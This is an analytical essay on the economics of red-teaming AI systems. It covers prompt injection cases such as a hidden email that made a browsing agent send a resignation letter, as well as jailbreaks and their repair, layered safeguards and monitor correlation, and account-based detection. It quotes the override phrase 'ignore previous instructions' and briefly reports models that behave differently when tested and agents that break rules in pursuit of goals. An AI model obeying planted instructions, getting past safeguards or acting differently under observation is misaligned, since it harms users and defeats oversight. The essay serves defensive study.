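# Attacker-defender cost asymmetry and the economics of red-teaming AI systems

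## Red-teaming, jailbreaks and the claim that attackers need only one hole

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it on its owner's behalf to find its failures before an adversary does. The practice comes from computer security, where a company may hire people to break into its own network, and where an old maxim says that a defender must close every hole while an attacker needs only one. If the maxim holds for AI models, developers start at a disadvantage that a larger testing budget may not remove. Whether it holds depends mostly on how much money and effort attackers must spend to find a flaw and defenders must spend to close one, and these amounts differ.

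A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in a controlled setting and together with the system's developers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes that definition and dates the company's use of outside testers to the 2022 launch of the image generator DALL-E 2. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on what such testing should cover or how to judge it, and reports a worry that some of it is done more for show than for protection.

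### One attack, from attempt to repair

A red team usually starts by deciding whom to imitate. According to Google Cloud, Google's team decides who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want before looking for a route. In an exercise that OpenAI made public in December 2025, the imagined attacker could only send the victim an email. The target was ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an "agent mode". OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that in this mode an AI agent views pages, clicks and types as the user would.

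eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal demonstration in which OpenAI used an AI system as an automated attacker. The attacker planted an email with hidden instructions in a user's inbox. While scanning the inbox to draft an out-of-office reply, the user's agent found the email, followed the instructions and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

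Engineers can use a finding like this once they have a report with the text that worked and a record of what the agent did after reading it. For its repair, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against attacks of this kind, tightened the safeguards around it and shipped both in an update, according to TechInformed.

The technique is called prompt injection. An attacker plants text in material an AI agent reads, and the text makes the agent act for the attacker instead of its user. David C gives an even plainer example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview.

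The number of such routes depends on the attack surface, the set of all attacks that a system's inputs, tools and permissions make possible. A chatbot that reads only what its user types has a fairly small one. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can also send mail has a much larger one, as OpenAI conceded about agent mode in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025). David C trusts limits on what an agent can do more than attempts to keep bad text away from it, and says it should not have access to powerful tools while it processes mail from random outsiders. This restriction works however the email is worded, but it also removes some of what people wanted the agent to do. The attack surface also includes ordinary software. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) points out that most AI systems consist of models embedded in many layers of traditional code, and that attackers target the weakest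 link, whether it is in the model or the code.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

In the Atlas example the user is the victim. Developers also worry about users who want a model's help in harming someone else, and they rely on safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Anthropic lists several for its Claude Fable 5 model, released in June 2026: training the model to decline, controlling who gets access, monitoring use after the fact, and running classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous requests or answers.

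A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak can be reused and works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or hacking. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares it to a recipe that consistently yields harmful and accurate information, unlike a one-off jailbreak that gets a model to say something toxic. Davies works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose testers attack models and then help developers fix the weaknesses they find.

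Studies differ on how many harmful requests a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal, so a count of universal jailbreaks means little without the threshold. The nonprofit FAR.AI sets the threshold at more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives no number and describes a universal jailbreak as a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours.

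### Three claims in one maxim

In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor quotes the maxim in its usual wording, "Attackers just need one vulnerability, defenders need to be perfect," and rejects it, arguing that defenders win whenever an attack costs more than it is worth. Security people also call the maxim the defender's dilemma, and *The Defender's Dilemma* is the title of a report by Libicki, Ablon and Webb for the think tank RAND. The maxim conflates three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

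One reading of the claim is that the defender's task is larger. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says attackers have to find one working path, while defenders have to deal with every system, account, dependency and business constraint. For a language model, the list would include every language it can read, every subject it knows and every tool it can operate. This reading is close to true by definition, but a large task is not necessarily an expensive one, because a single repair may close many holes at once.

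The claim can also mean that the attacker's search costs less. An attacker who will settle for any flaw can stop at the first one, whereas the defender must already have found that same flaw. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson made an arithmetical case for this by counting bugs. The cost of a search can be measured, unlike the size of the task, and it could turn out to be lower for either side. A developer, for example, can see inside its own model and read its own logs, which an outsider cannot.

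The remaining claim is that a single success is enough to do the harm. This is often true in a company network. TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) observes that in most places an intruder with a foothold on one machine soon controls the rest. With a language model, it depends on what the attacker got. The harmful projects that worry Davies need many exchanges with the model, so one bad answer gives an attacker little help. The closest equivalent to a foothold is a universal jailbreak.

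Developers have begun to write this distinction into their procedures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the most important component is capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what other tools already offer. Getting a model to knock a website offline gains an attacker little, since black-market services already sell that. The draft also scores how many kinds of task the jailbreak covers and how easy it is to find and use, so it does not treat every hole as equally serious.

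Later sections test each of the three claims.

### How a model's flaws differ from software bugs

The maxim comes from software, and flaws in language models are different in kind. David C compares them with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which someone types database commands into an input, such as a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers eventually fixed the underlying cause by passing the user's text to the database separately, as a parameter. The database engine can never interpret a parameter as a command, however cleverly the attacker words it.

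Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. A model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. Training can make it more likely to favour the instructions but cannot guarantee that it will. A filter for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is even less effective because there are, in David C's words, "infinite ways to rephrase an attack". The inputs are unbounded natural language, so a tester cannot try them all or even list every kind.

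Outputs also vary from run to run. Jeetu Patel, president of the network company Cisco, told VentureBeat that models "won't give you the same answer every single time". A tester who tries an attack once and gets a refusal has therefore learned little. If an attack works on one try in a hundred and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reports of an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of harmful requests on which an attack works, should state the number of tries.

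The security startup Gray Swan found that, within 15 attacks, prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to December 2026 figures reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters, so its developer can neither monitor its use nor withdraw it. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, which is surely too simple, about one attack in 650 would succeed against Gemini and one in six against Nemotron.

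A software patch removes a particular piece of faulty code, and an engineer can usually see which attacks depended on it. Retraining a model or its classifier on examples of an attack doesn't show which attacks will now fail, and a paraphrase may still get through. Anthropic notes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

There is still disagreement about how much harder the repair is. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and gives this as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. A patch region is a family of attacks that a single repair blocks. If patch regions are large, the defender has a manageable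 list of families to fix instead of an endless list of holes.

### What each side pays

Attacking a model takes time, skill and queries. Davies's team needed about ten minutes to break one model, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. The team has broken every model it has tried, so the better safeguards delayed the attack but did not prevent it. Anthropic's draft severity scale divides skill into expertise in the harmful field and expertise in coaxing language models. An attacker who can copy a published attack needs much less of the second. Every attempt also uses model queries, which cost money once there are thousands of them.

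The last cost to attackers is the risk of detection. They usually have to refine an attack through failed attempts, so David C advises developers to log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of Fable 5 customers' data so that it can study jailbreaks and shut them down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* admits that this policy has real costs with customers, so detection adds to the defender's costs too.

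Attackers differ in their motives and resources. Curious users, such as the hobbyist Pliny the Liberator, have spare time and want the achievement. SecurityWeek reports that Pliny claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after its release. Criminals want a return on their effort, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. States can pay for specialists and wait for months. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that state-associated attackers were actively using AI in their operations. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so the model itself may also be an adversary.

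Defenders pay for testing before anyone attacks. Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and in the final month Anthropic doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. Defenders must repair each flaw that turns up and test again after each repair. Classifiers also use computing power for as long as the model is in service, on harmless requests as well as dangerous ones.

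The drawback of safeguards that users notice is that models refuse legitimate requests. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than a thousand adversarial prompts, pairs each prompt with a harmless counterpart, because a model can score well on safety by refusing too much. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests a safety margin, and the aim is that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers still obtains nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

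Three days after that model's release, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. The method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same and classed the jailbreak as minor. Because it could not verify users' nationality, it had still withdrawn the model from everyone, and access did not return until July 1, nearly three weeks later. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though that figure does not cover future variations on the technique. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests than the old one, mostly during routine coding and debugging.

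## Why a small attacker can find a flaw that a large defender has missed

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson imagined two men testing the same software. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants a list of informers from a British Army computer. Brian works for the British Army and has to find the flaws before Paddy does. The software is the size of Windows 2000 and has a million bugs, each of which takes a tester an average of a billion hours to find. Paddy has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which give him 10 million hours a year.

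If testing is random and the bugs are independent, the chance that a tester has found a particular bug after t hours is 1 − exp(−t/MTBF), where MTBF is the mean time between failures, here a billion hours. If the software has N bugs, the tester should expect to find N(1 − exp(−t/MTBF)) of them. In the first year, Paddy should expect to find one bug and Brian 9,950, or about 1% of the total.

Paddy's bug is no easier or harder to find than the rest, so the chance that Brian has already found it is also about 1%. Brian has done 10,000 times as much work as Paddy and found about 10,000 times as many bugs, but he has almost certainly missed the one Paddy uses.

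The paper instead gives Brian 100,000 finds and a 10% chance of having Paddy's bug. Those figures would follow from 100,000,000 hours of testing a year, ten times what Brian has. Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* gives the correct figures, 10,000 and 1%, in the 2001 version of its chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance*. There Brian reaches 100,000,000 hours only by drafting all of Britain's 50,000 computer science graduates, which may be where the paper's numbers came from. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, the matching chapter of the 2020 edition, Anderson changed the hours to 10,000 for the attacker and 100,000,000 for the defender, which makes 100,000 finds and 10% correct.

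Correcting the slip strengthens the conclusion. In the paper, Brian also finds Paddy's bug after ten years, but at 10,000,000 hours a year he would have only a 9.5% chance of finding it by then. Even with the drafted graduates, the chance would be 63%. For a 90% chance, he would need 2.3 billion hours, which would take 230 years at the original rate.

Paddy, the attacker, can use any bug, so his expected wait to find one is MTBF/N, where MTBF is the mean time between failures for each bug and N is the number of bugs. Brian, the defender, must find the same bug Paddy found, and his chance of having done so depends only on t/MTBF, where t is the time he has spent testing. The worst case for a defender is therefore a system with a great many flaws that are each very rare.

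### What the example assumes

In real software, unlike in the example, some bugs are harder to find than others. Testers find the easy ones first, and the remaining ones are progressively harder to find. Studies of large systems, beginning with IBM's mainframes, found that after t hours of testing and repair the chance of failure on the next test is roughly k/t, where the constant k depends on the quality of the code and the scope of the testing. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, explained this pattern with statistics that physicists use for gases.

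Under the k/t rule, ten times as much testing makes an attacker's search ten times as long. Testing helps the defender much less in the example with identical bugs. If Brian repairs every bug he finds in 10,000,000 hours of testing, Paddy's expected search grows from 1,000 hours to 1,010, and after 100,000,000 hours of testing it is still only 1,105. The UK AI Security Institute's experience looks more like the k/t rule, since its testers took far longer to break the newer of two models. But these were different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

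Real testers don't search at random. Anderson notes in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that software can seem very reliable after one person has tested it at length, and then show several bugs quickly when someone else takes over. A developer whose red-teamers all think alike may test for many hours without covering the places where an outsider would look. Hiring a more varied team should help.

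### Three ways out, and which of them a language model allows

Anderson considered three ways a defender might escape this disadvantage. The first is that only a few of the bugs matter. If 1% of them affect security, Paddy needs 100,000 hours to find a useful one and has to recruit about 100 helpers. This is partly true of language models, because most jailbreaks unlock a single behaviour and a long harmful project needs a universal one. But it only makes the attacker's search longer. Brian's chance of having already found the bug that Paddy's group eventually finds is still 1% for each year of testing.

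Defenders can also overcome this disadvantage by making the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. Developers cannot do this inside a language model, where the same parameters produce both the refusals and the answers, but they can do it in the software around an agent. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that a monitor can enforce a ban on named actions exactly if it sees every action a program takes and can stop each one. For example, such a monitor could enforce a rule that an agent may never send email outside the company. It does not help when the harm lies in the text itself, as with instructions for making a weapon.

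The defender's remaining way to overcome this disadvantage is a single repair that removes many bugs. Anderson's example is the stack overflow, a common memory error. If half the critical bugs were of this type, a new compiler might remove them all. In the 2008 edition of *System Evaluation and Assurance*, Anderson was more guarded, noting that the industry had spent many years on an incomplete fix for stack overflows while new classes of bugs kept appearing. Language model developers rely heavily on this kind of repair when they retrain a model or a classifier on examples of an attack and hope that the repair covers far more than those examples.

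### Why updating the guardrails changes the question

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), of the US standards agency NIST, argues that for any fixed set of guardrails, some prompts will get past it. This appears to rule out complete success whatever the developer does. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. The proof uses statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". If a checker could verify such a statement for a large n, a short program could use the checker to find and output the prompt, making the statement false.

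The step from this result to jailbreaks is not rigorous. The unprovable statements are about how long a program must be to generate a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. The claim also requires that legitimate requests get through, because a guardrail that blocked every prompt would stop every attack.

Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce any finite text, a guard that blocks everything forbidden and passes everything else exists only when an algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. An algorithm can decide this for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on code that would do harm if someone ran it, because no algorithm can predict what every program will do. Any guard that blocks all such code must also block infinitely many permitted texts. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) has a similar proof for agents,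 and adds that no finite blacklist can stop every dangerous program. Guardrails can still be useful despite these results, because an infinite number of errors can be a tiny share of the requests people make. Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate.

Vassilev's theorem applies to guardrails that stay the same, and Vassilev recommends continually searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the rules to cover them. If a developer does this, every version will still have a hole, but it matters more how long each hole stays open and whether an attacker finds it in that time.

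Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when such updating succeeds, before turning to how much of it a defender should buy. In their model the defender tests in rounds, and they make three assumptions:

- **Discoverability:** in every round, each attack that still works has at least some minimum chance e of being found.
- **Effective repair:** the defender closes each reported attack by the next round.
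- **Retention:** an attack that the defender has closed stays closed.

Suppose first that the attack surface is finite and contains N attacks. A particular attack survives one round with probability at most 1 − e, and t rounds with probability at most (1 − e)^t. The probability that at least one of the N attacks survives t rounds is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. So if T is the round in which the defender closes the last attack, P(T > t) ≤ N(1 − e)^t. This bound shrinks towards zero as t grows, so under these assumptions the defender finishes with probability 1.

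How long that takes depends far more on e than on N. With 1,000 attacks and a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each per round, it takes about 11,500 rounds to be 99% confident that none is left. With a million attacks and the same e, it takes about 18,400 rounds, only 60% more. The number of holes to close, which the maxim emphasises, therefore adds little time by itself, while flaws that are hard to find add a great deal. If each hour of Brian's testing counts as a round, e is one in a billion, and 99% confidence takes about 18.4 billion hours. Brian is certain to finish eventually, but it could take him more than 1,800 years.

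The attack surface of a real model also grows. Longer context windows, which let a model take in more text at once, made possible jailbreaks that fill the window with examples of bad behaviour. New tools and permissions open further routes. Majumdar and Chavan show that if each attack has some fixed chance of discovery per round once it becomes possible, then with probability 1 the defender eventually closes each one permanently. However, they may never all be closed at the same time. For example, if a developer closes one attack in each round and the next release always makes a new one possible, no attack lasts more than a round, but an attacker who needs only one always has one to find.

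The argument also holds under slightly weaker assumptions. If a repair works only some of the time, with probability at least r, then e × r replaces e and the defender needs more rounds, provided that failed repairs don't damage earlier ones. Testing can also taper off, but not too fast. If the chance of finding a flaw in successive rounds is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the defender is still certain to find it eventually. If the chance is 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the defender has an even chance of never finding it. A developer who tests hard before launch and then loses interest could be in the second situation.

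Defenders also discover some flaws only after someone has used them. Majumdar and Chavan allow for findings from incidents in the field as well as from automated tests and human red teams, but fixing a flaw after an incident prevents a repeat without undoing the harm already done.

### How much one repair can close

So far we have assumed that each repair stops only one attack. A language model has too many possible prompts for that to work. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (the chunks of text it reads), there are 10^500 possible prompts of just 100 tokens, and no tester has a realistic chance of hitting a given one at random. The defender can only make progress if the repair for one attack also stops similar attacks.

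Majumdar and Chavan give formulas for the gain when attacks fall into such patch regions. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and a tester draws one at random each time, with repeats allowed. When k attacks are still open, a draw hits one of them with probability k/1,000, so the next success takes 1,000/k draws on average. These waits add up to about 7,485 draws as k goes from 1,000 down to 1. On average, the first 500 attacks take fewer than 700 of those draws, and the last attack alone takes 1,000.

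If the 1,000 attacks fall into ten families of 100, and one repair closes a whole family, the same calculation with ten in place of 1,000 gives about 29 draws, a reduction of more than 99%. That reduction depends on the families being about equally easy to hit. If one of the ten contained a single attack, finding it would take 1,000 draws on average, however quickly the other nine were found.

When patch regions are applied to Anderson's numbers, the result depends heavily on the size of the regions. In the table's scenario, Brian tests for one year and repairs everything he finds before Paddy starts.

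| Bugs closed by one repair | Chance that Brian has closed a given bug | Bugs still open, on average | Paddy's expected search for one bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 990,000 | 1,010 hours |
| 10 | 9.5% | 905,000 | 1,105 hours |
| 100 | 63% | 368,000 | 2,718 hours |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 45 | usually nothing left to find |

With families of 1,000, there is a 96% chance that Brian closes every bug in his single year. Paddy, Brian and the number of bugs are the same in the first row and the last. Under the maxim, the attacker has a large advantage when repairs are narrow, but almost none when they are broad and lasting.

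### Whether repairs to models generalise

Some repairs work against more than the examples used to make them. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a small, cheap add-on to a model, trained on a dataset of harmful requests and tested against several published jailbreak methods. Some of these methods reword a request, while another searches for strings of tokens that break the model's refusal. With the add-on in place, the attacks' success rate fell to 0% on every behaviour tested. The result covers only the methods and behaviours in the test, however, and an attacker can try others.

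Published attacks also tend to become less effective over time. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a single model family. This suggests that developers can weaken whole methods, not just block individual prompts.

The security company Sangfor put a filter for a language model into live service on March 30, 2026, and monitored what got past it until June. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes six of the threats it found, and the company trained a new version of the filter for each. Three were unfamiliar ways of disguising a request, and three were harmful subjects that the filter had not covered, such as help with gambling. A repair that caught every disguise for a known subject would still have missed the new subjects. The original filter was trained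 on about 200,000 examples, yet new kinds of threat appeared in real traffic within three months.

None of this directly measures the size of a patch region, which requires repairing one failure and then trying its neighbours. *PatchBench* (2026) provides 400 jailbreaks for this purpose, each checked by hand and confirmed to work on the particular model under repair. It is meant for repairs that adjust a model's internal activity as it runs. After each repair, the tester checks whether paraphrases, changes of format and translations of the attack now fail, and whether similar but harmless prompts still get an answer. The harmless prompts are essential because, without them, a repair that blocked everything nearby would look very broad even though it would drive users away.

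### Whether repairs last

The assumption that a fixed flaw stays fixed has the most evidence against it. In ordinary software, rewriting code brings back about 20% of the old bugs unless automated tests catch them, according to a rule of thumb in the 2008 edition of *System Evaluation and Assurance*. Repairs to AI models can be lost in more ways. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how training a model for one narrow task can change what it refuses elsewhere, and how merging separately tested add-ons can undo the safety of each. It also warns that a behaviour that training seemed to have removed may return when a user rephrases the request or a developer trains the model further.

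A newer model can be less safe than the one before it. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used the same automated attacks on three Anthropic models. Resistance improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but Fable 5.1, a minor update, lost most of the gain. The subjects where the model was weakest also changed, so an operator who still relied on the Fable 5 results after the update would have been guarding the wrong ones.

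*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found a similar reversal in Google's open-weight Gemma models. The attack success rate was 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Each model had only three runs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but Gemma 3 had the highest rate in every run. Between 1.4% and 7.9% of successful attacks on one generation also worked on another. This low overlap is reassuring about old attacks, but it is weak evidence that repairs lasted, because two models with different training could fail on different prompts even if nobody had repaired anything.

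*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) provides less direct evidence, because it concerns agents that break rules in pursuit of a goal, with no attacker involved. Across nine pairs of older and newer models, misconduct fell in five and rose in four. The largest increase, for Grok, was 22.8 percentage points. These studies show that a developer cannot assume a new model will retain earlier safety improvements, but they compare whole models rather than tracking individual repairs, so they cannot show how often a fixed flaw returns.

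A defender cannot keep every family of attacks closed if repairs occasionally come undone. Suppose a defender faces ten families and, in each round, has a 10% chance of finding and closing each open one. If repairs are permanent, the defender soon closes all ten. But if each closed family has a 1% chance per round of reopening, then in the long run at least one of the ten is open 61% of the time. More testing reduces that figure but never brings it to zero.

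Majumdar and Chavan suggest that developers keep every confirmed attack in a growing collection, along with harmless prompts, and release an update only if it blocks every attack and none of the harmless prompts. They built a small version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, on top of an existing tool for attacking models. The check covers only the stored prompts, so extending it to a whole family of attacks would take a separate argument. It also takes many runs, because a single retest of a model shows little. To be 95% confident that an attack's success rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 tries without a success. For a collection of 1,000 attacks, that is 299,000 runs for every update.

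## How layers and detection raise the attacker's costs

If repairs sometimes stop working, a persistent attacker will usually find some family of attacks that succeeds. In a 2018 essay, Gaynor accepts this about ordinary systems but denies that it settles whether the attacker wins. No large system is free of vulnerabilities, so sorting large systems into secure and insecure would label them all insecure. Gaynor prefers to ask what an attack costs, what skills it takes and what the attacker would gain. Gaynor's test is whether an attack costs more than it is worth, and that cost includes avoiding detection as well as finding the flaw.

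Much of what security teams do raises the attacker's costs without removing any vulnerability. A sandbox walls a program off from the rest of the machine, so an attacker may need a second flaw to get anything useful. Scrambling stored passwords leaves a thief with less to sell. Monitoring can reveal an intruder before the theft is complete. Gaynor argues that monitoring even reverses the maxim, because the attacker now has to avoid every mistake that could alert the defender.

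### Alternative paths and stacked layers

Each extra path into a system gives an attacker another chance to succeed. If there are 100 independent paths and each has a 1% chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is 63%, the same as the chance of at least one success in 100 tries at an attack that works 1% of the time. Adding safeguards along a path lowers the attacker's chances. If a system has only one path, with three safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get through.

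Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) combines attack paths and layers in one formula, P(breach) = 1 − ∏paths(1 − ∏layers b), where b is the chance of getting past a given layer and ∏ means "multiply together". The table applies the formula to layers that each stop 90% of attacks.

| Layers on every path | 1 path | 10 paths | 100 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 65% | more than 99.9% |
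| 2 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

With 100 paths and three layers, adding a fourth layer lowers the chance of a breach from 9.5% to 1%. To get the same result by closing paths, the defender would have to find and close 90 of them. This is a good argument for safeguards such as a classifier that checks every answer from a model, since the developer doesn't need to know which wording an attacker will use.

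But the extra layer has to cover every path. In a Cloud Security Alliance example with invented numbers, a direct attack on a company's database has to pass three defences and succeeds one time in a billion. An attacker who tricks a developer into giving up login details succeeds about one time in 2,200. Strengthening those three defences further would barely reduce the company's risk.

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how many layers a defender needs as the number of attackers grows. With five attackers and ten independent layers that each fail 43% of the time, the chance of a breach is about 0.1%. By the same formula, adding 17 equally weak layers would keep the chance at about 0.1% against five million attackers.

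### When layers share a weakness

These figures depend on the layers failing independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing. They also compared seven real AI safety techniques and tentatively concluded that many of them could fail under the same conditions. For example, developers may be unwilling to accept the loss of performance that a technique requires.

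Most stacks probably fall between these extremes. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the formula for two layers that see the same input. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that passes both is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). For two layers that each miss 10%, the result is 1% with no correlation, 4.6% with a correlation of 0.4 and 10% with perfect correlation.

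Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested single and paired checks on 560 actions that a system should stop an AI agent from taking. Some checks were language models acting as judges, and another was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the bad actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rules missed 13.4% alone and 1.3% when paired with a judge, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

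Adding more judges therefore improved detection much less than the multiplication suggests. Four judges were equivalent to about 1.65 independent layers when Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss, and using judges from different companies helped little. A layer's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to its value. An extra pack of rules reduced the rule layer's misses by 20%, but any three of the judges together already caught everything the extra rules added.

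A few fixed rules may not be enough. In Yang's study, they missed 52.9% of the bad actions in a set of cases from areas they did not target. Nobody in the study was trying to get around the checks, and an attacker who knows a fixed rule can write an action that doesn't match it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two open-weight models, using attacks that adapted to each defence. They could not show that any two safeguards' failures were more correlated than the results of two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards. Much of the correlation came from the requests, since some harmful answers are easier to extract whatever the safeguard. On the main model, a classifier cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards had no clear effect. The classifier let through 19% of attacks that used a different method.

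Adding layers also makes a system refuse more harmless requests, because a request fails if any one layer blocks it. This limits how many layers a developer can add. Lohn's 27 weak layers would refuse 24% of harmless requests if each independently blocked 1% of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, although measurements of its separate layers had predicted 60%.

### How detection uses up accounts

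An attack that takes many steps gives the defender many chances to detect it, just as having 100 paths gives an attacker many chances to succeed. If an attack takes 100 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of alerting the defender, the chance of detection is 63%. Someone using a language model for a long harmful project runs this risk even after a jailbreak works, because the project needs many exchanges. Detection may still come too late, since the developer can't take back an answer it has already sent.

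Searching for a jailbreak also puts the attacker's accounts at risk. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, and the developer closes the account after a failed attempt with probability 0.05. On any attempt, the chance of success is 0.001 and the chance of losing the account is 0.999 × 0.05, or 0.04995. The attacker therefore succeeds with a given account before the developer closes it with probability 0.001/(0.001 + 0.04995), or about 2%. On average, the attacker needs about 51 accounts, including the one that succeeds.

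Each account lasts for about 20 attempts, and the attacker makes about 1,000 attempts in all, the same number as without detection. Detection adds the cost of the identities. If the developer doubles the chance of catching a failed attempt, the attacker needs about twice as many accounts but no more attempts. Halving the chance that an attempt succeeds doubles both the accounts and the attempts needed.

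This example assumes that the attacker can resume the search from a new account and that the developer learns nothing from the old ones. A developer that studies the logs may fix the weakness the attacker was trying to exploit. It may also notice that many accounts share a payment method and close them all at once.

Lohn studies attackers who learn as they go. A defence they break stays broken unless the defender detects them and repairs everything. In Lohn's example, with 15 defences and 100,000 attackers, each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a defence and a 5% chance of being detected. Lohn puts the chance that any attacker gets through at less than 5%.

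That figure is far too low, because the formula assumes that every attacker needs the average of 285 attempts. Among 100,000 attackers, a few will need far fewer. If only failed attempts risk detection, as in the account example, an attacker has a 51% chance of beating a single defence before being detected, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of beating all 15. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 gets through is then 99%.

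Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. With 22 defences instead of 15, the chance of a breach falls below 5%. Doubling the detection rate while keeping 15 defences would lower it to about 1%. About one more defence can offset each doubling in the number of attackers, provided the defences are independent.

### When detection costs the attacker little

Detection is a weak deterrent if accounts are cheap. University of Cambridge figures show that verifying a fake account by text message cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.08 in Russia and $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025. An AI developer can ask for more than a phone number, but groups have still obtained accounts in bulk. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges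 with Claude.

Those laboratories wanted Claude's answers to train their own models, not jailbreaks. But if each account had the 2% chance in the example, 24,000 accounts would produce about 470 successes. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests that developers may want stronger identity or payment checks, because monitoring an account over time is less effective when its owner can easily replace it.

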